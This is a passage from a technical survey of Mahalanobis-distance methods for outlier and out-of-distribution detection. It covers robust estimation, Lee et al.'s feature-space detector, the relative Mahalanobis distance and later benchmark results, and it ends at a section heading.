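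A wrong h can also be stable. If a few extreme outliers mask a group of moderate ones, every fit may separate only the extreme ones and accept the rest. The method therefore adds a smaller term for how much the estimated mean and covariance matrix differ between the two fits, since these vary widely once the subset contains outliers. This wasn't enough in one simulation with 400 samples and 40 features, where 35% of the samples were outliers, half of them near and half far away. The method chose an h of 82.5% of the data, which would include the near outliers. Removing the most extreme 20% of the samples and repeating the procedure solved the problem.

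For the 100 counterfeit banknotes, the method chose h = 84, almost the same as the 85 that Li and Jin found with their distance peak. A harder test used 1,096 light spectra of cantaloupe melons at 256 wavelengths. A method with chi-squared cutoffs flagged 456 or 496 spectra, depending on which of the two usual values of h it started from. The stability method flagged about 192, of which 189 belonged to a single variety measured under several lighting conditions. Heng and colleagues attribute the difference to features so strongly correlated that the chi-squared approximation fails. Their stability method uses only the order of the distances.

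When features outnumber samples, the method runs ROBPCA first and searches for the most stable combination of q and h. For 180 glass samples with 750 wavelengths, this search gave three components and an h of 62.5% of the data, which implies about 68 outliers. ROBPCA flagged 51 samples with h at 70% and 73 with h at 50%, so masking probably hid some outliers at the larger h.

Heng and colleagues also analysed 1,050 breast tumours with 2,000 genes each. The usual rule, based on the share of variance explained, selected ten components, while the stability method selected two. They then compared the outliers with the tumours' oestrogen receptor status, which they had left out of the analysis. With two components, the outliers included 217 of the 238 tumours without receptors and 59 of the 812 with them. With ten components, they included 207 and 90. Tumours without receptors are a real subtype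 of the disease, so these outliers, like the galaxies in the sky survey, are mostly valid data.

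## Class-conditional distances on neural network features

The Mahalanobis distance suits features with a stable meaning, such as the length of a nose or the weight of a car, but pixels have no stable meaning. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and moving the subject slightly to the left changes most of them. The clearest pattern in the covariance matrix of such data is that neighbouring pixels have similar values, so D² computed on pixels mostly measures roughness, and a smooth picture of almost anything gets a low score. Whether a picture shows a horse depends on many pixels jointly, in a way that a covariance matrix cannot represent, as the staircase example showed.

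In a network trained to classify images, the last layer before the output describes each image with a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called deep features. The output layer can only take weighted sums of these features, so training has to move the features of different classes apart.

### Why not use the network's own confidence?

The output layer computes a score w_c·f(x) + b_c for each class c, where f(x) is the feature vector of input x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability, called the softmax confidence, is the simplest novelty score. A low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input.

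But confidence measures only how much more likely one class is than the others. In the earlier example of two equally common clusters at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, the probability that a point x belongs to the upper cluster is 1/(1 + exp(−6x)). This probability is closer to 1 at x = 30 than at the cluster's centre, although x = 30 is 27 standard deviations from the centre and has a D² of 729.

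*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) found such overconfidence in a network trained to recognize surgical instruments. When the network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on normal images and 94% on images from another kind of operation, with robotic instruments.

### Class means and a tied covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring distances between feature vectors instead. Their basic detector needs no retraining of the network:

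1. Run every training image through the network and record its features.
2. Compute the mean m_c of each class c.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix S from all these deviations together. This is the tied covariance.
4. For a new input, compute D² to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The score is

min over c of (f(x) − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − m_c).

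The symbol-reading machine described earlier used the same rule, flagging a symbol only if it was far from every class.

Tying the covariance matrix across classes helps when there are few samples per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each. With 512 features, the covariance matrix of a single class has rank at most 499, so it has no inverse. The pooled matrix uses 50,000 deviations from 100 class means, which leaves 49,900 degrees of freedom, so it is invertible unless some feature is constant or redundant. With about 97 samples per feature, the estimation error in S makes the D² of new normal points only about 1% too large, and the error in the class means adds another 0.2%. Separate matrices would make D² about 11% too large even with 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10.

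A drawback of pooling the covariance is that every class gets the same shape. Suppose class A has variance 9 on one feature and 1 on another, class B has the reverse, and both are equally common. The pooled variance is then 5 on both features. A point 6 units from A's mean along A's narrow feature is six standard deviations away and should have a D² of 36. The pooled matrix gives it 36/5 = 7.2, just below the usual cutoff of 7.38. A point 6 units away along A's wide feature also gets 7.2, although it is only two standard deviations from the mean.

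Real classes probably differ in shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the tied covariance "implausible". A softmax layer compares directions more than positions, so the features of each class tend to stretch outwards from the origin along their own direction. They show this with a two-feature network trained to recognize handwritten digits, where the classes spread out like spokes and no single ellipse fits them all. This may be why separate matrices beat the tied one on near OOD images in the tests by Maciejewski and colleagues.

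A shared matrix also makes it easy to add a class later. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance matrix, and give the new matrix a weight of 1/(C + 1) in the shared one, where C is the number of existing classes. They tested this by starting with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the rest one at a time. The area under the curve that plots accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones was 40.0% for their method and 32.7% for a softmax layer updated with a few stored examples.

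### The softmax argument

Why should the features of a class be Gaussian at all? Lee and colleagues argue from the form of the output layer.

Their first premise is a standard result. Suppose the features z of class c are Gaussian with mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and a share β_c of all inputs belongs to class c. The logarithm of the class density is, apart from a constant,

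−½zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the classes. The probability of class c given z is therefore proportional to exp(w_c·z + b_c), with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance, the posterior probability of each class is exactly a softmax. Because the network's output layer is also a softmax, Lee and colleagues conclude that its features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a tied covariance.

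The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise runs only from Gaussian classes to a softmax. Many other distributions lead to the same output. Suppose the density of class c is

h(z)·exp(w_c·z)/Z_c,

where h is any non-negative function for which the densities have finite totals, and Z_c makes each total equal to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c is β_c·h(z)·exp(w_c·z)/Z_c divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The factor h(z) cancels, which leaves a softmax with b_c = log β_c − log Z_c. The Gaussian case is the one where h(z) = exp(−½zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

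For example, let two equally common classes have a single feature z that is never negative, as in many networks. One class has the density exp(−z) and the other 3·exp(−3z). The probability of the first class given z is 1/(1 + 3·exp(−2z)), which has exactly the softmax form. Yet both classes are strongly skewed rather than Gaussian, and they do not share a covariance, because their variances are 1 and 1/9.

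Statisticians knew this well before 2018. *A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) traces the general result to a 1975 paper by Efron. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that linear discriminant analysis depends on the assumption that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, while logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, does not.

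Matsuda and Hyvärinen (2018), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation*, divided a softmax network's probability for one class by its probability for another and applied Bayes' rule. This determines the ratio of the two class densities but leaves a factor h common to both "totally unknown". Their h is a function of the image, but the same calculation applies to features.

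A novelty detector needs the common factor h, which a classifier can ignore, because h determines how quickly the density falls as an input moves away from all the classes. The output layer's weights contain no information about h.

### The evidence for Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They assigned each test image to the class with the smallest D² and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). They considered this notable because classifiers built from class densities usually do much worse when trained from scratch. A two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 features showed ten clearly separate clusters.

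Both results show that the class means and the tied matrix separate the known classes well. They provide little evidence about whether the classes are Gaussian, because assigning an image to the nearest mean uses only differences between distances, and the common factor cancels again in those differences. Testing the Gaussian assumption requires examining the distribution of the features within each class.

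The reviews that NIPS published with the paper (2018) raised similar doubts. One reviewer was unsure whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable, especially for layers far from the output, and asked why all classes should have the same covariance matrix. After reading Lee and colleagues' response, the reviewer still wanted more analysis and clearer justifications.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis detector succeeds mainly because of low-variance feature directions that contribute little to classification.

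### Perturbing the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic score. The first changes each input slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class, computes how D² to that class would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers D²:

x̂ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓD²).

It then computes the score of x̂ instead of x. The step from x to x̂ makes the input look more normal, whereas an adversarial attack uses the same kind of step to make a classifier fail.

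For a small ε, D² falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradients with respect to the pixels. The step therefore helps if normal inputs have larger gradients than OOD inputs, because their D² then falls further. Lee and colleagues showed that the step helped but didn't explain why, and a reviewer criticized them for this. The step size ε also matters, and they chose it from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

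The second technique combines scores from many layers. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, and in some tests their distances detected OOD images better than those from the last layer. At each chosen layer, Lee and colleagues averaged every channel over the image to get one feature per channel, then estimated class means and a tied covariance matrix. Their final score was a weighted sum of the layers' scores, with weights fitted by logistic regression to separate normal from abnormal validation images. They expected unhelpful layers to get weights near zero.

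### The 2018 results

Lee and colleagues tested the contribution of each technique with a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD inputs. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs detected when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, which is 100% minus FPR95, and the AUROC:

| Score | OOD inputs detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5 | 89.9 |
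| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| With perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| With layer combination | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| With both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

ODIN, the best detector at the time, also uses the softmax output. It divides the class scores by a constant before applying the softmax, and perturbs the input to raise the confidence.

The plain Mahalanobis distance detected far fewer OOD inputs than ODIN, so the final method's lead over ODIN comes entirely from the two additions, either of which alone was enough to overtake it. ODIN also perturbs its inputs, so the fairest comparison is with the last-layer distance computed on perturbed inputs, which led by about 6 percentage points. Without perturbation on either side, the plain distance led softmax confidence by 22 points. Distances in feature space therefore had an advantage in this test, but a much smaller one than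 the headline comparison of 96.4% with 32.5% suggests.

The full method also did well at detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it detected those from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner with an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. One reviewer thought this result was unlikely to last.

Lee and colleagues also trained the ResNet on fewer images, and on images with some random labels. Their detector still performed well, while softmax confidence and ODIN got worse. A reviewer said the comparison was not exactly fair, because both other methods depend on the classifier's predictions, which poor training directly worsens.

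### Tuning on the inputs to be detected

The main objection to these results is that the detector was tuned on the same kind of novelty it was tested on. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the OOD data set that they later tested on, although the test images themselves were different. A reviewer wrote that this reduces the task to a "toy problem of two class classification". A user who already had examples of the novel images could simply train a classifier on them.

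Lee and colleagues had anticipated this problem and ran a second set of tests that needed no OOD data for tuning. They replaced the OOD validation images with adversarial examples, which they made from normal images with a simple attack. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs that the ResNet versions detected under each kind of tuning. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of objects, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

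| Normal data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, adversarial tuning | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 95.5 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 49.2 | 33.5 |
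| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 45.6 | 31.6 |

This answers part of the objection. The Mahalanobis method outperformed ODIN in every row, and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers it still beat the plain distance. But with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it lost 21 to 50 percentage points. A user without OOD examples should expect results closer to those in the adversarial columns.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the method on kinds of novel data it had not been tuned on. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN was 98.2% when they tuned the method on LSUN images, but 43.4%, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers. Tuning on LSUN and testing on house numbers did less harm, with an AUROC of 92.5%. With house numbers as the normal data, the choice of tuning set hardly mattered, but a user cannot tell in advance which of these cases applies.

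### Back to the last layer

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) retested about 40 detection methods under the same rules in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For CIFAR, they tuned methods on images from 20 TinyImageNet categories that do not appear in the tests. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives AUROC (%) for near and far OOD inputs.

| Normal data | OOD inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, combined layers |
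|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 84.2 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 89.7 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 58.7 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0 | 55.4 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2 | 74.3 | 67.5 |

The ranking from 2018 is completely reversed. Combining layers made the distance worse in every row, and softmax confidence beat both versions. On the near tests for CIFAR-10, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 49.9% for the last layer and 92.3% for the combined layers, close to the 95% that a score with no information would get.

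The choice of test images probably explains part of the reversal. Lee and colleagues used shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images released with ODIN. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes these images because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Early layers are well suited to detecting such artefacts. By contrast, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so their images differ in content but hardly in edges, colours or sharpness.

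Early layers can still help when the novelty lies in how an image was made. On the three medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, the combined layers ranked first of 24 methods, with an average AUROC of 96.1% on near OOD inputs, compared with 78.6% for the last layer. In microscope images of tumour tissue, they detected a change of scanner with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 58.6% for the last layer. But they did much worse on a different tumour type imaged with the same scanner at the same institution, so Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the overall result is potentially misleading. They also fitted the layer weights on validation images from the same OOD data sets as the test images, so the original objection applies here too.

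Researchers now usually use "Mahalanobis detector" to mean the plain version. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and Janiak and colleagues both define it with one feature vector per input, class means and a tied covariance matrix, with no layer weights. It has nothing to tune on OOD data, but it detects OOD inputs poorly on many networks.

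The original score uses only the smallest D². *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) improves on it by also using the other class distances from the last layer. Kim and Yoon observed that a normal input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot between classes, while those of OOD inputs tend to vary less. *MahaVar* therefore subtracts α times the variance of the class distances from the smallest D², which lowers the novelty score of inputs that clearly belong to one class.

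On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, this raised the AUROC of the plain distance from 80.2% to 86.8% and lowered its FPR95 from 62.9% to 52.3%. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since it reached an AUROC of 59.9% on its own in a related test. The method also reintroduces a little tuning, because Kim and Yoon choose α with OOD validation images. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and with one of the networks, raising α to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%.

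## Which feature directions reveal novelty, and the relative Mahalanobis distance

The distance to the nearest class mean adds up hundreds of squared deviations, one for each eigen-direction of the tied covariance matrix. Two groups of researchers examined these directions individually to see which ones separate OOD inputs from normal ones. One group found that the directions with the least variance do, while the other found that the directions with the most variance do.

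### Signal in the low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi worked with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 512 features, and used images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. They first tested which principal components matter for classification. A logistic regression on the first 9 components classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503 components, accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Nine is a sensible choice, though they call it arbitrary, because ten class means span at most nine dimensions and training pushes those means far apart.

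To test detection, they defined the partial Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only the terms yᵢ²/λᵢ for a chosen set of components. They also defined the marginal distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the training images and ignores the classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| Distance | All components | Components 10–512 | Components 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class mean | 93.92 | 94.05 | 88.09 |
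| Marginal | 93.92 | 93.94 | – |

The last 503 components detect house numbers as well as the full distance. The first nine, which hold about 70% of the variance, do slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance, at 89.33%. The first row uses components computed after subtracting the class means. The classification test did not subtract them, so it corresponds to the second row, where the result is the same. The marginal distance also shows that class labels do not help the detector in this test.

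Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute this to the house-number images being more spread out than the CIFAR-10 images, even along components with very little variance, where D² is most sensitive.

Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the Mahalanobis score does not measure classification confidence, contrary to what Lee and colleagues' derivation had suggested. If so, it should complement ODIN, which does use confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to the logistic regression that combines the layers. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on TinyImageNet images, which they had not used for tuning, the AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the marginal distance and 86.3% for both together.

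### Signal in the high-variance directions

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) did a similar analysis in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD inputs. They trained a Wide ResNet with 640 features. Along the 120 eigen-directions with the most variance, the OOD images had clearly larger average distances than the normal ones. Along the remaining directions, the averages were similar. Those directions still add random variation to the sum, and the full distance reached an AUROC of only 74.9%.

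They also computed the partial distance for every possible cut-off. As they added directions one at a time, starting with the one with the most variance, the AUROC rose to 79.7% with 76 directions and then fell. Leaving out the top directions made detection worse. The marginal distance, which had done well on house numbers, reached 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

### How both findings can hold

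House numbers are far OOD inputs for a network trained on animals and vehicles, and they may change many of its features slightly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images differ mainly in which objects they show, so the difference should appear mostly in the features the network uses to tell objects apart.

Small differences in many features can add up and make OOD inputs easy to detect. Suppose there are 1,024 independent features, so the D² of normal inputs has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of 45. If OOD inputs have a 10% larger standard deviation than normal ones on all but one of the features, their D² is about 215 higher on average. The AUROC is then 99.9%, although any one of those features alone would give only 53%.

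Ren and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which only one of 1,024 features is informative. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The two normal classes have means of −1 and +1 on the first feature, the OOD inputs have means of −3 and +3, and all other means are zero. The typical OOD input is therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean on the first feature, and that feature alone would be enough for perfect detection. But this difference adds only 64 to D², and the random variation of the other 1,023 features reduces the AUROC to 83.1%.

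Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, describe a similar contrast on ImageNet. Far OOD inputs largely fail to activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class, while near OOD inputs activate them much as normal images do. To detect near OOD inputs, Shin and Kim take the 16 directions most active for the predicted class and compute D² within them, using that class's own covariance matrix. Adding this score to each of 18 existing detectors improved near OOD detection on all seven networks tested. Using 16 random directions gave no gain over a strong Mahalanobis baseline, so the signal seems to lie in directions tied to the class.

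Near novelty can also lie in low-variance directions. A scratched object closely resembles an intact one, yet in the MVTec AD test in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, the defects showed up mainly in the low-variance components. Each detector's normal data in that test came from a single object category, so it contained no differences between classes.

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the features of normal images, and computed D² on the reconstruction errors. In microscope images of cells, the ratio of OOD errors to normal errors was 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. Using D² instead of the plain length of the error raised the AUROC on near OOD images from 77.8%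 to 83.4%. But they measured that ratio on far OOD images, which the plain length already detected almost perfectly, so it may not explain the gain on near ones.

The distinction between near and far is therefore only a rough guide. It is more useful to ask whether the novelty changes the features that separate the known classes or the features they share.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which suppresses the shared directions without requiring the user to choose a cut-off. It builds on earlier work in which Ren and others compared the densities from two generative models, one for the data and one for their background. Let D_c² be the squared distance to the mean of class c under the tied covariance matrix S. Let D₀² be the marginal distance, computed from the mean m₀ and covariance matrix S₀ of all the training features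 together. The novelty score is

min over c of (D_c² − D₀²).

This is a likelihood ratio in another form. If f_c is the Gaussian density of class c and f₀ is that of the background, then

log f_c(x) = −½D_c² − ½log|S| − (p/2)log(2π),

and the same formula with D₀² and S₀ gives log f₀(x). Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

D_c² − D₀² = −2 log(f_c(x)/f₀(x)) + log(|S₀|/|S|).

The last term is the same for every input and class, so the relative distance ranks inputs by how much better the best class fits them than the background does.

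If S and S₀ are both averages over all n samples, then S₀ = S + B exactly, where B is the covariance matrix of the class means, weighted by class size. Whitening with S turns S into the identity. With C classes, the whitened class means differ along at most C − 1 perpendicular directions. In every direction perpendicular to these, all the class means coincide with m₀ and both matrices have a variance of 1. A deviation of u in such a direction adds u² to both D_c² and D₀², so it cancels in the relative distance.

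Along a direction where the class means have variance b, a point at position u, measured from m₀, contributes

(u − m)² − u²/(1 + b),

where m is the position of the class mean. If the class means are widely spread, b is large and the contribution is almost the same as in the ordinary distance. If they nearly coincide, the two terms almost cancel.

With 100 classes and 640 features, at least 541 whitened directions have no effect on the relative distance. The rest are the directions a linear classifier would use if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix. The relative distance therefore discards the kind of information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful for detecting house numbers.

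In the simulation with one informative feature, that feature has a variance of 0.0625 within each class and 1.0625 overall. For an OOD input at +3, it contributes 4/0.0625 − 9/1.0625 = 55.5 to the relative distance. For a normal input at its class mean of +1, it contributes 0 − 1/1.0625 = −0.9. The other features no longer add noise, and the AUROC rises from 83.1% to 100%.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give a second justification. They assume that new classes can always appear and that the means of all classes, known and new, come from one broad Gaussian distribution. They prove that the relative distance then closely tracks the log odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one. The proof requires many samples per class and class means spread much more widely than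 the points within a class.

### When the relative distance helps

Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on images, chatbot requests and DNA. The DNA data consist of sequences of 250 bases, with 10 classes of bacteria as the normal data and 60 others as OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| Normal data | OOD data | Network | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
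| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| DNA | Other bacteria | Trained from scratch | 53.1 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Chatbot requests | Other requests | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| Chatbot requests | Other requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 |
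| DNA | Other bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9 | 72.0 |

ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and BERT is a language model. For DNA, Ren and colleagues pretrained a model of the same type on DNA sequences. Fine-tuning here means further training on the labelled normal data. The relative distance helped a great deal with features from pretraining alone, but after fine-tuning it did slightly worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on images and chatbot requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate the classes, so the subtraction has little left to cancel.

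DNA is the exception, and there the ordinary distance was also unstable. With a network trained from scratch, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 steps to 53.1% after 500,000, even though the network's accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off. A user without OOD examples could not have known when to stop training to get the best result from the ordinary distance.

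The gains over softmax confidence were much smaller. For the networks trained from scratch, confidence reached 80.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on DNA. With the fine-tuned DNA model, the two scores were practically equal, at 72.0%. This is consistent with the algebra, since both scores depend on differences between classes.

In other tests too, the relative distance improves detection most where the ordinary distance does poorly. On near OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, Linderman and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC from 58.9% to 80.2%. With ImageNet as the normal data, Shin and Kim report an increase from 55.4% to 76.7% for a ResNet-50, but only from 79.0% to 80.0% for a vision transformer.

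The relative distance still assumes that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues found that the matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differ by more than sampling error can explain. They then gave each class its own matrix, pulled towards the shared one by an amount learned from the data. This raised the AUROC for near OOD inputs from 89.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 80.0% to 70.7% on ImageNet. They suspect that the ImageNet score fell because, with 768 features, each matrix had too many entries to estimate.

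### What the subtraction can lose

In the simulated example, suppose an input lies at a class mean on the first feature but 100 standard deviations from the mean on one of the others. This adds 10,000 to the ordinary D² and nothing to the relative distance. If OOD inputs vary 10% more widely on all the shared features, the AUROC is 99.9% with the ordinary distance but 50% with the relative one. These deviations lower an input's likelihood under the class and background distributions by the same factor, so the ratio of the two likelihoods stays the same.

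Standard tests with far OOD images do not show this loss. In Linderman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the AUROC for far inputs rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. In Shin and Kim's comparison, it rose from 74.1% to 86.2% for the ResNet-50 and stayed at 92.6% for the vision transformer. Real images of unfamiliar things probably also change the features that separate classes. Exact cancellation is less common on ImageNet because its 1,000 class means can differ in up to 999 directions, and the vision transformer has only 768 features.

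A broken sensor or corrupted file, however, could push a shared feature far outside its normal range while the input still resembles a known class in every other respect. The detector has already computed D₀², so a user can set a separate alarm for large values with almost no extra computation.

### Modern image models fit neither account

Janiak and colleagues looked for useful directions in a range of pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the normal data. For each eigen-direction, they measured how much more it adds to D² on average for OOD inputs than for normal ones. They then recomputed the FPR95 using only the first K or only the last K directions, varying K.

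Some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 categories, did best with mainly the low-variance directions. A large average difference between OOD and normal inputs did not guarantee good detection. One version of BEiTv2 had larger differences than another along many directions but detected OOD inputs no better. The average difference ignores how much scores vary between inputs, and that variation also determines how far the two groups overlap.

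Janiak and colleagues also compared the ordinary and relative distances on 22 models. The relative distance lowered the FPR95, averaged over five OOD data sets, for 15 of them. The table shows four of the models, with FPR95 in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02, trained on ImageNet-21k | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-21k | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Large, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 25.3 | 26.9 |
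| DINOv2, trained without labels | 33.8 | 41.4 |

For the 17 models trained or fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the relative distance lowered the FPR95 by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Four of the other five models improved by 9 to 20 points. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that the subtraction helps most before fine-tuning.

DINOv2 is the exception. It was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it should have benefited from the relative distance, but detection got worse on all five OOD data sets. The largest loss was on NINCO, a near OOD set, where the FPR95 rose from 42.4% to 57.7%. For this model, the background distance apparently contained useful information about near novelty. Training history alone is therefore not enough to determine which distance will work better, and choosing between them requires testing on realistic OOD inputs.

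### Adjusting the covariance for each input

The relative distance subtracts the same background model for every input. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, instead change the covariance matrix each time a new input arrives. They worry that unusual training images inflate the variance in some directions and so hide OOD inputs that deviate along them. Their method has four steps:

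1. Scale every feature vector to length 1, and compute the class means and the tied covariance matrix S.
2. Find the directions in which the training features vary least, called the residual space.
3. For a new input f, take the part f_r that lies in the residual space, and replace S with S − f_r f_rᵀ.
4. Invert this matrix and compute the distance from f to the nearest class mean.

Subtracting f_r f_rᵀ reduces the variance along the input's own residual direction. Guo and colleagues describe this as making the distance more sensitive there, but the algebra shows that it usually does the opposite. Let t = f_rᵀS⁻¹f_r. The new squared distance to the mean m_c is

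D_c² − (f_rᵀS⁻¹(f − m_c))²/(t − 1).

If t is greater than 1, the adjustment lowers the distance. For example, suppose a residual direction has a variance of 0.01, and an input deviates by 0.5 along it and nowhere else in the residual space. The deviation normally adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to D². After the subtraction, the "variance" is 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24 and the contribution is 0.25/(−0.24), or about −1, so the method almost removes the deviation instead of magnifying it.

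A negative variance could also make the whole squared distance negative. Guo and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if t is below 1. If t is above 1, the squared distance is still not negative as long as

(s − 1)² ≤ (t − 1)(q − 1),

where g = m_c − (f − f_r), q = gᵀS⁻¹g and s = f_rᵀS⁻¹g. They argue that the condition holds when t and q are both much larger than 1, as they found on ImageNet.

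So when t is large, the method discards most of the input's residual component, much as the relative distance discards shared directions. The results also follow a similar pattern. Averaged over six OOD data sets, the FPR95 for a ResNet-50 fell from 80.6% with the ordinary distance to 51.8% with this method. It barely changed for a vision transformer, from 27.1% to 26.9%, and fell from 39.3% to 38.2% for DINO, an earlier model trained without labels.

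Scaling the features to length 1 and using an unadjusted covariance matrix lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 to 60.4%, so much of the gain does not come from the adjustment. The rest of the gain required restricting the adjustment to the residual space, since subtracting the input's full feature vector from S left the FPR95 at 60.5%.

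## Feature norms, collapsed classes and normalization

Much of the gain from Guo and colleagues' method came from its first step, scaling every feature vector to length 1. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied this step on its own. They wanted to know why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some image networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, yet its FPR95 on the near OOD images of NINCO was 58.2%. A vision transformer with an accuracy of 84.5% had an FPR95 of 31.3%. Müller and Hein suspected that SwinV2-B's features do not fit the assumption behind the tied covariance, that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

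### Three tests of the Gaussian model

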